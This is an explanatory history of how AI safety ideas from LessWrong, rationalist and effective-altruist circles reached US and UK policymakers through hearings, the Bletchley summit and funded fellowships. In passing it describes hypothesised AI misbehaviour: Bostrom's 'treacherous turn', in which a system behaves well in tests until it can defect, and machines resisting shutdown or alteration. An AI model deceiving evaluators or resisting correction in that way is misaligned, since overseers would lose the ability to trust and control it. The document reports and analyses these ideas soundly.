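# How AI safety ideas from online forums reached government officials

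## What were the ideas, and how do officials normally take in expert advice?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. One strand deals with the possibility that very capable systems could escape human control or cause human extinction. That worry dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in an essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient. From the mid-2000s, people with little standing in universities or politics developed much of the argument behind the worry on blogs and web forums. By 2023 officials in Washington and London were using their terms. By 2026 their ideas appeared in American bills, and senior members of the Trump administration were attacking them.

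### LessWrong, the rationalists and effective altruism

The central forum is LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that economist Robin Hanson and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in November 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early 2009 and filled it with his own posts, grouped into "sequences" to be read in order. They are mainly about how people reason badly and how they might reason better. LessWrong's team members still send newcomers to these essays and call themselves "very big fans" of Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. The people who use this site and related blogs make up the rationalist community.

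LessWrong's contributors write about history, economics, self-care and much else, but AI has a special place there. The team that runs the site says this is because the study of AI overlaps with the study of reasoning, and because the site grew out of Yudkowsky's writings. It adds that many members wanted to improve the world as much as they could, and became convinced years ago that AI would matter enormously to humanity's future. The team says its own main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well, so the forum has never been neutral on the subject.

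Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) traces it to Oxford University in the 2010s. A LessWrong post, *Why should EA care about rationality (and vice-versa)?*, contrasts EA's goal with that of rationality, which is to think clearly. Much EA work is unrelated to computers. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists global health, animal welfare and the protection of future generations among the movement's causes, and AI risk falls under the last of these.

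Rationalists and effective altruists overlap less than outsiders tend to assume. A quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as effective altruists, according to *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, an essay by someone who has moved in both circles since 2011. In EA's own survey that year, 7% had learned of the movement through LessWrong, more than through GiveWell and Giving What We Can, two of its best-known charity organisations, combined. The two scenes mix a good deal in the San Francisco Bay Area but hardly meet in some other cities. Some rationalists complain that effective altruists took their key ideas from odd corners of the internet and then looked down on the people there. A common complaint in return is that rationalists would rather talk than get anything done.

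On AI the two came together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field of alignment to Yudkowsky and the institute he founded, and reports that many prominent researchers credit his writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them in. EA contributed organisation and money. It accounts for a small part of global health work, but because it took up AI risk so early it dominates AI safety. (Transformer's own main funder comes out of the same movement.)

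### What the ideas say

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in a 2003 paper. A sufficiently capable machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would turn everything within reach into paperclips. It would do this because its designers gave it a goal that left out nearly everything they cared about, not because it bore anyone malice.

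The example assumes a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks. Forum writers thought it could arise through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design, the better version improves it again, and the cycle speeds up. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The classic argument is that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to prevent its makers from changing that goal or switching it off, that it would be able to do so, and that people would then have no second chance to get the goal right.

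Each link is open to dispute, and much depends on whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with stable goals. Transformer counts the premise that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims that LessWrong has historically endorsed. An official may also accept one of the ideas without the rest. People could lose control of a system well short of superintelligence, and someone could use a perfectly obedient system to commit mass murder.

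An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and is now among its harshest critics, objects to the second half of that definition. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that ordinary listeners take the phrase to mean the death of everyone, but that some of the people who coined the vocabulary would also consider it a catastrophe if people survived but never radically re-engineered the species. This objection applies more to the philosophy behind the term than to its use in government, since a legislator can want to prevent extinction without holding any view about re-engineering humanity.

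The term "AI safety" has no settled meaning. The simplest definition covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field use the term. A civil servant who reads "AI safety" may think of biased hiring software when the writer meant the risk of human extinction.

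Forecasts of AI progress, or "timelines", affect how urgently officials need to act. A government can wait for better evidence if dangerous systems are fifty years away, but it has to act on the evidence it has if they are five years away. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treated such forecasts as essential for planning work on AI safety and governance. They used the Delphi technique, a structured way of collecting and pooling expert opinion, to identify which questions and methods forecasters should prioritize. They also noted that the field had no published consensus on its direction.

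*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" because a researcher must show that an unacceptable failure will not occur, and a success rate of 99.9% may hide the one case that matters. The field's checking habits do not yet meet that standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. The result is rough, since the sample was small and had only one coder.

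### One community or several?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the fullest attempt to describe these groups as a single body, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. It appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of an online journal. The researchers asked which social, intellectual and organisational habits hold the field together. The method was qualitative, an analysis of four "core sites", which the abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists:

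- web forums and career advice, through which the community builds itself
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

The researchers argue that people who care about effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", and that the four practices reinforce one another. A student might find the forum, take its career advice, read its forecasts, and then write papers that answer questions raised there. The researchers conclude that members are sure to keep contributing to the global debate because they have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

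Reporting by Transformer supports the view that alignment researchers form a closed circle. Some publish first, or only, on LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working professionally in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual academic venues. One common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Many academics long considered the field "very fringe".

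Frazier sees a looser group that has no formal membership and can't be precisely defined, and he stresses that its people come from many countries and professions. But the group looks this varied partly because he counts scholars who raised similar doubts without joining anything. A broader definition makes the group look more diverse and makes it harder to speak of a community that acts.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues describes in detail how the community reproduces itself but offers very little on its effect on governments. None of the four sites is a government office. To show influence, a researcher would need to know what officials believed beforehand, whom else they heard from, and what they would have done otherwise. Those officials were also hearing from AI companies and reading newspapers. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily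 effective", but offered no measurement. She said the project began in 2022, when money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was pouring into the field and she wanted to see what it would do. The issue's contributors, most of them critics of the industry, also reviewed one another's papers. None of this undermines the description of forums and prizes, but the claim about policy remains a hypothesis.

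### When experts persuade governments

The phrase "epistemic community" comes from the study of international relations, where it has a stricter meaning. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes the definition from the political scientists Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler: a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge useful for policy. Members share beliefs about causes and values, a standard for valid knowledge, and a policy project. The nuclear strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are a textbook case. Ahmed and colleagues require only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The forum writers met this looser definition early on, but they had the shared beliefs and policy project that Haas requires long before they had the recognition.

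Belfield draws on work by Mai'a Cross, published in 2013, for the conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers, and understand what they and the other parties want.
3. There is "policy field coherence": respected numbers exist, the matter involves technical systems, and the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
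4. The experts step in early, or at a technical stage of the process, before the terms of debate have set.
5. They are credible, and their coalition is more cohesive and more certain than its competitors.

In 2020 Belfield judged that all five conditions favoured the AI community. By this he meant a far larger group than the rationalists, including engineers, professors, students and campaigners, and his examples ranged from the campaign against autonomous weapons to staff protests at Google. He worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he was assessing a movement he belonged to. He scored the conditions by his own judgement, after the successes he wanted to explain had happened. Those successes were mostly in getting subjects onto the agenda. For instance, campaigners had got a United Nations forum to discuss autonomous weapons but had not won a ban.

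The third condition is the hardest for the forums' ideas to meet. Belfield pointed out that researchers could count biased decisions and machine errors, but not the victims of weapons that no army had yet deployed. Extinction is an extreme case of the same problem. The fourth condition depends on timing. Belfield expected the subject to lose its novelty and become more partisan, and warned that the window for influence "may be shrinking", though he doubted that it would close.

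### Inside a congressional office

Access, the second condition, usually means access to staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue between Orpheus and hath, gives the most detailed description of this access. Orpheus, who was then working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Most of the meetings were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents. From most to least influential, the ranks that matter for legislation are chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and then interns and fellows. A fellow is an expert who joins an office for a fixed term, often paid by an outside organization.

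Orpheus estimated that a typical staffer had about a hundred priorities, and found that many wanted answers to basic questions, such as what a large language model is. In roughly one office in ten, the member of Congress was interested enough to consider introducing a bill on AI or taking a core part in someone else's. Only about four staffers in the whole series both cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help advance a bill. These are one advocate's impressions, formed when AI was heavily covered in the news, and staffers are expected to be polite to visitors, so their interest may be overstated. Still, the impressions suggest that the literature on AI risk had to go through a few dozen overstretched people, most of them generalists, to reach the members who vote.

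Congressional committees help members' offices by dividing up the subject matter, keeping more specialised staff, holding hearings, and amending bills before the full chamber sees them. Agencies gather written evidence. In 2023, for example, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, invited comments on how to hold AI systems accountable, and Orpheus was helping to draft a reply. Think tanks condense research into reports and briefings. Some governments appoint experts directly. The European Commission assembled a group of 52 from universities, industry and civil society, and Belfield reports that the commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that its work would form the basis of EU regulation.

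Researchers normally write longer and less specific documents than an office can use. The reply to the agency was more than twenty pages long, and Orpheus later regretted its length. Halfway through the meetings, a printed one-page summary of the proposals and who was making them took its place. Staffers repeatedly asked for draft legislation, even a short version, and Orpheus thought they took visitors who brought some more seriously. A researcher can argue in a paper that someone ought to license the most powerful AI systems and stop there, but a bill has to name the agency, say which systems need a licence and set the penalty. Once those choices are on paper, a staffer can show them to colleagues, object to a clause or hand the text to the committee.

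An intermediary is a person or body, inside or outside government, that explains research to officials. Orpheus did this for two months as a visitor. A fellow can do the same job from within the office. Fellows rank lowest, but Orpheus noted that they can have real influence on a subject where the member or the legislative director trusts them as the expert.

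## How did the ideas get from web forums to government by the end of 2023?

Some of the central ideas are older than the web. In his *Written Testimony* to the US Senate in July 2023, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In his 1960 essay, Wiener added that if people start a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, published the argument for recursive self-improvement in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they need ever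 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about loss of control, badly specified goals and recursive self-improvement before the forum writers did. The forum writers spent two decades working out the details and recruiting other people to the problem, which the three earlier writers had not done.

### From mailing lists to a book

In the 1990s the Extropians mailing list brought together people who expected technology to transform the human body and mind. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all posted there. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that it would probably be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it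 safe goals, and he argued this on his own mailing list, SL4. Newcomers had to piece the full argument together from old emails until Overcoming Bias and LessWrong published it as essays that people could read in order.

Yudkowsky had no degree, and a civil servant could hardly cite his blog. Bostrom had academic standing. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which backed Overcoming Bias in its early years, and in 2014 Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*.

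Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have humane aims. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal would give a machine reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off or altered. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system behaves well because this serves its aims, then stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. If that can happen, a good record in safety tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom drew openly on the forums, and discussed at length Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

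Executives read *Superintelligence* soon after it was published. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI.

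Academics could cite it too. Russell listed it in a footnote for senators, beside a paper he had written with Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher. Russell had reached the problem of control partly on his own, from the standard definition of AI as a machine that achieves the objectives people give it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more harm. But he also knew some of the forums' ideas, since the 2009 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI".

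### Readers inside the companies

The forums' readers and their acquaintances also helped build the industry. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the London company DeepMind, sought out the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became an early backer. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing, because Yudkowsky had spent most of the intervening years trying to stop people from building such systems unsafely.

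Researchers also took the ideas into AI companies and non-profits. Paul Christiano, who had written about alignment on LessWrong as a student, later led OpenAI's alignment work and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The same year, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. By the time presidents and prime ministers wanted to question the heads of AI companies about extinction, several of those executives had known for years the argument that AI could cause it.

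### Early readers in government

In October 2016, a committee of President Obama's science council discussed superintelligence in a report on the future of AI. It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, is the best-documented early reader in Britain. In March 2019 he devoted several pages of a very long blog post, *On the referendum #31* (Cummings, 2019), to alignment. He quoted Yudkowsky on how hard it would be to design a machine that neither resists being switched off nor presses the switch itself. He also quoted Russell and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued that rational systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. His reading list included Yudkowsky's papers and Twitter account, an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, and "AI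 nationalism" by the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

Cummings called himself "extremely non-expert" and reported that two physicists thought human-level AI was more likely 50 to 80 years away than 20. He was less careful when he quoted Legg as thinking that human extinction "will probably occur". Legg's sentence, from a 2011 interview on LessWrong, began with "Eventually", and he went on to distinguish extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years.

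Cummings held no government post when he wrote about alignment. He entered Downing Street as Boris Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020). On 2 January 2020, *'Two hands are a lot'* (Cummings, 2020) advertised for data scientists, policy experts and "assorted weirdos" to work in government, and opened with a quotation from "Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI expert, LessWrong etc". The quotation is about why able people stay out of government, not AI. New Statesman (2020) described the post as an open invitation to apply. Forum users urged one another to do so, while Downing Street insisted that the normal recruitment rules applied. Cummings left in November 2020. His posts show that the prime minister's closest adviser read the forums and took alignment seriously, but they contain no sign that he turned that concern into policy while in office.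 In 2019 he had seen "almost zero overlap" between the people who worried about AI safety and the world of government.

The overlap had grown a little by September 2021. In one sentence of Britain's National AI Strategy, published that month, the government promised to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most mental tasks.) Somebody in the British government had therefore picked up the forums' vocabulary more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

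In America, members of the movement tried to get one of their own elected. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than* (2022) reported that he received $11 million in support from a political action committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, and that one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn lost the Democratic primary.

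### ChatGPT and two open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Officials who had never read a paper on AI could now talk to an AI system themselves. Judging by the questions congressional staffers asked visitors the following spring, most of the staffers knew very little about AI.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter. The letter called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. The signatories included Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The letter cited *Superintelligence* as well as work by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of large language models. Gebru and Bender replied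 within days that the letter distracted from harms that companies were already causing.

No leading laboratory paused as the letter asked. Yudkowsky had refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In a magazine essay a week after the letter, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and predicted that otherwise everyone on Earth would die. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the essay, and people in the briefing room laughed.

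Two months later the mood had changed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reports that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

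The sentence proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about pauses, licences or export controls could all sign it. That also made it easy for politicians to quote, but left officials to work out what to do. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" by June. Cummings had reported in 2019 that researchers feared this kind of swing from complacency to panic.

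### The Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee on technology. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's sentence about the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity, from a 2015 blog post that recommended Bostrom's book. Altman had written about humanity's survival, but Blumenthal suggested that he might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare in the long term.

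Ten weeks later Blumenthal understood it differently. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell, all of whom had signed the CAIS statement. Blumenthal told them that each of their testimonies reinforced the public's nightmares, and spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He later said that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and imagined a system that decided on its own to contaminate Washington's water supply.

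The witnesses emphasised different dangers. Amodei concentrated on the nearer-term danger that AI would help people make biological weapons. Russell gave much of his paper to bias, manipulation, false information and lost jobs. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AGI, and said that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a rule banning only the systems that posed an existential risk. He proposed instead that regulators define some clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and take any product that did these things off the market. This would give companies a strong reason to find out how their systems worked.

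Senators adopted the ideas selectively. Blumenthal wanted licences, outside testing and a new agency, but he said a pause was not going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, worried more about the power of a few corporations and America's dependence on chips from Taiwan.

From September to December, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The 6 December meeting was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its guests included Bengio and Russell, but also people with very different views, such as Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

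MIRI had a seat as well, 23 years after its founding. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, for the meeting, told the senators that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment was human extinction. He reasoned as follows:

1. Developers will probably build systems that surpass people at most mental tasks, and progress will not stop at the human level, just as it did not stop there in chess.
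2. Developers "grow" these systems by training and do not understand how they work, so they cannot reliably give them the goals they intend.
3. A more capable system whose goals conflict with human interests would displace people much as people have displaced other species, without any need for malice.

Bourgon granted that existing systems posed no existential threat. His conclusion depends mostly on the second step of his argument, which rests on MIRI's own assessment that alignment is very hard and that humanity is nowhere near solving it. A reader who expects developers to solve alignment gradually, as they build and test each new system, can accept most of the rest of the argument without accepting his conclusion.

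He asked for an office with the power to license the most advanced systems, mandatory tests for dangerous abilities, and a register of who owned advanced chips and where they were. He also wanted an international alliance that would confine the most powerful hardware to a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He quoted Hinton twice as an authority, once from a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, but did not name Yudkowsky.

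### The British route

At the start of 2023, the British government had little interest in new AI rules. In March it promised a "pro-innovation" approach, which Hayward still described as "keenly light touch" on 31 May. But in April the government had announced a £100 million expert taskforce on the largest AI models, with a structure based on the unit that had bought Covid vaccines.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, also heard about the danger directly from the companies. New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and asked why they had signed a statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS did not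 publish that statement until six days later, so either Sunak had seen it early or the two people who described the meeting to TIME confused two events. Downing Street's own account, issued the day of the meeting, listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed, so the statement's publication cannot have prompted that discussion.

The companies promised Sunak that they would let the government test their models before release. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and he appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth was the investor whose essay Cummings had recommended in 2019. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* had published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which Russell cited to the Senate. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, became Sunak's representative for the summit. In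 *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, Clifford (2019) had praised the annual report on AI that Hogarth wrote with Nathan Benaich.

Hogarth had to build almost from nothing. In a post for the AI Safety Institute, he recalled that when he arrived in June the technology department employed exactly one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state. By September he had an advisory board. Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary business, carries the minister's statement naming its members:

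| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | University AI researcher |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
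| Matt Clifford | Technology investor and summit representative |

Of the seven, only Christiano had come from the forums, and three were security officials. The research staff had closer ties to alignment. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped plan the research. The director was Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run Sunak's domestic private office. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists CAIS and ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's centre, among the first partner organisations. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

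Computer Weekly reported that by early September the taskforce claimed to have researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience, a tenfold increase in 11 weeks. Hogarth (2023) raised the figure to 150 years on 30 October. Both figures are totals for the whole team, so they are a poor measure of its size, but it was clearly growing very fast for a part of the civil service.

The companies' promise of access turned out to be vague. Officials asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and would let anyone who had them run a copy. The companies refused. TIME reports that officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have made it. Officials did get one safeguard, an agreement that the companies would not log what the testers did. Officials feared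 that a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The government had no legal power to demand more and needed to stay on good terms with the companies.

Before the summit, officials consulted more widely than their critics often acknowledge. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) drew on over 50 experts between April and September, starting before the extinction statement appeared. Reviewers of the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), included Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for his scepticism about claims of existential risk.

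*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) described a speech he gave a week later, in which he raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely to a superintelligence, and that extinction could follow, but said people need not lose sleep over it yet.

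The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. The AI Safety Institute counts 28 signatories to the summit's declaration, including the United States, China and the European Union. Sunak got the wording he wanted, as *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, quotes the summit's conclusion that powerful AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He also made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Washington announced an institute of the same name that week, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI, but with roughly a tenth of the British institute's budget. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had studied AI governance at Bostrom's institute before she joined OpenAI. According to TIME's *Jade Leung*, she left OpenAI in October 2023 for a much lower salary.

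Careers like that drew suspicion. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's dossier, asked how ties to OpenAI and effective altruism had helped one recruit, and noted that the founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company. Byline Times (2023) asked whether public money was serving private interests, but also quoted the government's assurance that Hogarth had a duty to identify any conflicts. The links were real and show how small the group of people involved was, but neither publication identified a decision that the links had changed.

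### Preparation or sudden demand?

One explanation is that the events of 2023 resulted from the community's two decades of preparation. The other is that ChatGPT frightened officials into looking for advice, and the people who had worried about AI the longest were the easiest to find.

The timing favours the explanation that demand for these ideas rose suddenly. Bostrom's book had been in print for eight years when ChatGPT appeared, and it had persuaded executives and a few advisers but had influenced very little policy. The White House had considered the argument in 2016 and set it aside. Bankman-Fried had spent millions backing a candidate who lost a primary in Oregon. Then, in less than a year, the British government went from having one AI researcher to having an institute. Several of the most influential converts were also responding to the technology itself. Bengio told the Senate that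 recent advances had led him to shorten his estimate of when AI would reach human level, and Hinton gave a similar reason. Both could see what the new models could do without reading LessWrong.

Governments' demand for advice on AI does not fully explain who was invited, because other groups were just as ready to give it. Researchers on bias and surveillance had helped shape the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and the European Union had been drafting an AI law since 2021. Yet just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the British government had shut out the people whom AI already affected most.

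The alignment researchers had some advantages over these rivals. Bengio, Hinton and the heads of the leading companies had signed the warning, and the critics of those companies could not match those names. Tests of whether a model could copy itself or help with weapons made sense to the security officials on Hogarth's board, and ARC Evals had already tried some out. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) argues more bluntly that billionaires bought respectability for "cranky, esoteric fringe ideologies". Donors did pay for many of the organisations involved, but money does not explain Hinton's support, or why the same donors had achieved so little in government before ChatGPT.

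Preparation therefore seems to explain who was available and what they proposed, and sudden demand explains why officials wanted those proposals in 2023. Demand also limited what governments adopted. They chose proposals that companies would accept, such as voluntary testing, a summit and a research institute. The pause, the model weights and Bourgon's worldwide restrictions on chips would have cost the companies a great deal, and no government had secured any of them by the end of the year.

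## Who are the experts placed in offices and think tanks, and who pays them?

In Washington, donors had also spent years paying people to work in or near government. The largest early funder of AI safety policy work was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supported fellows inside congressional offices and federal agencies, as well as think tanks whose researchers advised those offices and sometimes went to work in them.

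### How a fellow reaches an office

The best-known fellowship belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Remco Zwetsloot co-founded in 2022. Zwetsloot, a political scientist, worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that CSET kept meeting applicants who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them.

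Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no legal entity of his own, so the funder housed the project at first and put up almost $3 million for the 2022 class. By his account the process works like this:

1. Donors give money to Horizon.
2. Horizon selects candidates and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers.
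3. Candidates and possible hosts interview each other. If both sides agree, Horizon funds the placement.
4. The fellow works full time for the host for one or two years. Fellow and host decide on the work between them, and a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in government.
5. Horizon helps the fellow find a permanent job.

Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the current salary as $130,000 for most fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Technology companies pay far more. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

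The host gets a specialist at little or no cost to its own budget, a generous offer to an office where one assistant may have a hundred priorities. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. It also quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who later investigated such fellowships, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

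By October 2023, the fellows were working in the offices that mattered most for AI bills. Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), found Horizon fellows working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who ran the AI Insight Forums with Schumer. Photographs show at least two of the fellows inside the September forum. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

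Not all the fellows worked on AI, let alone on extinction risk. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and was busy with a commission on biotechnology. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip-making. The committee then hired that person permanently. Zwetsloot's favourite example was a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

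The programme has grown since. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, probably from late 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

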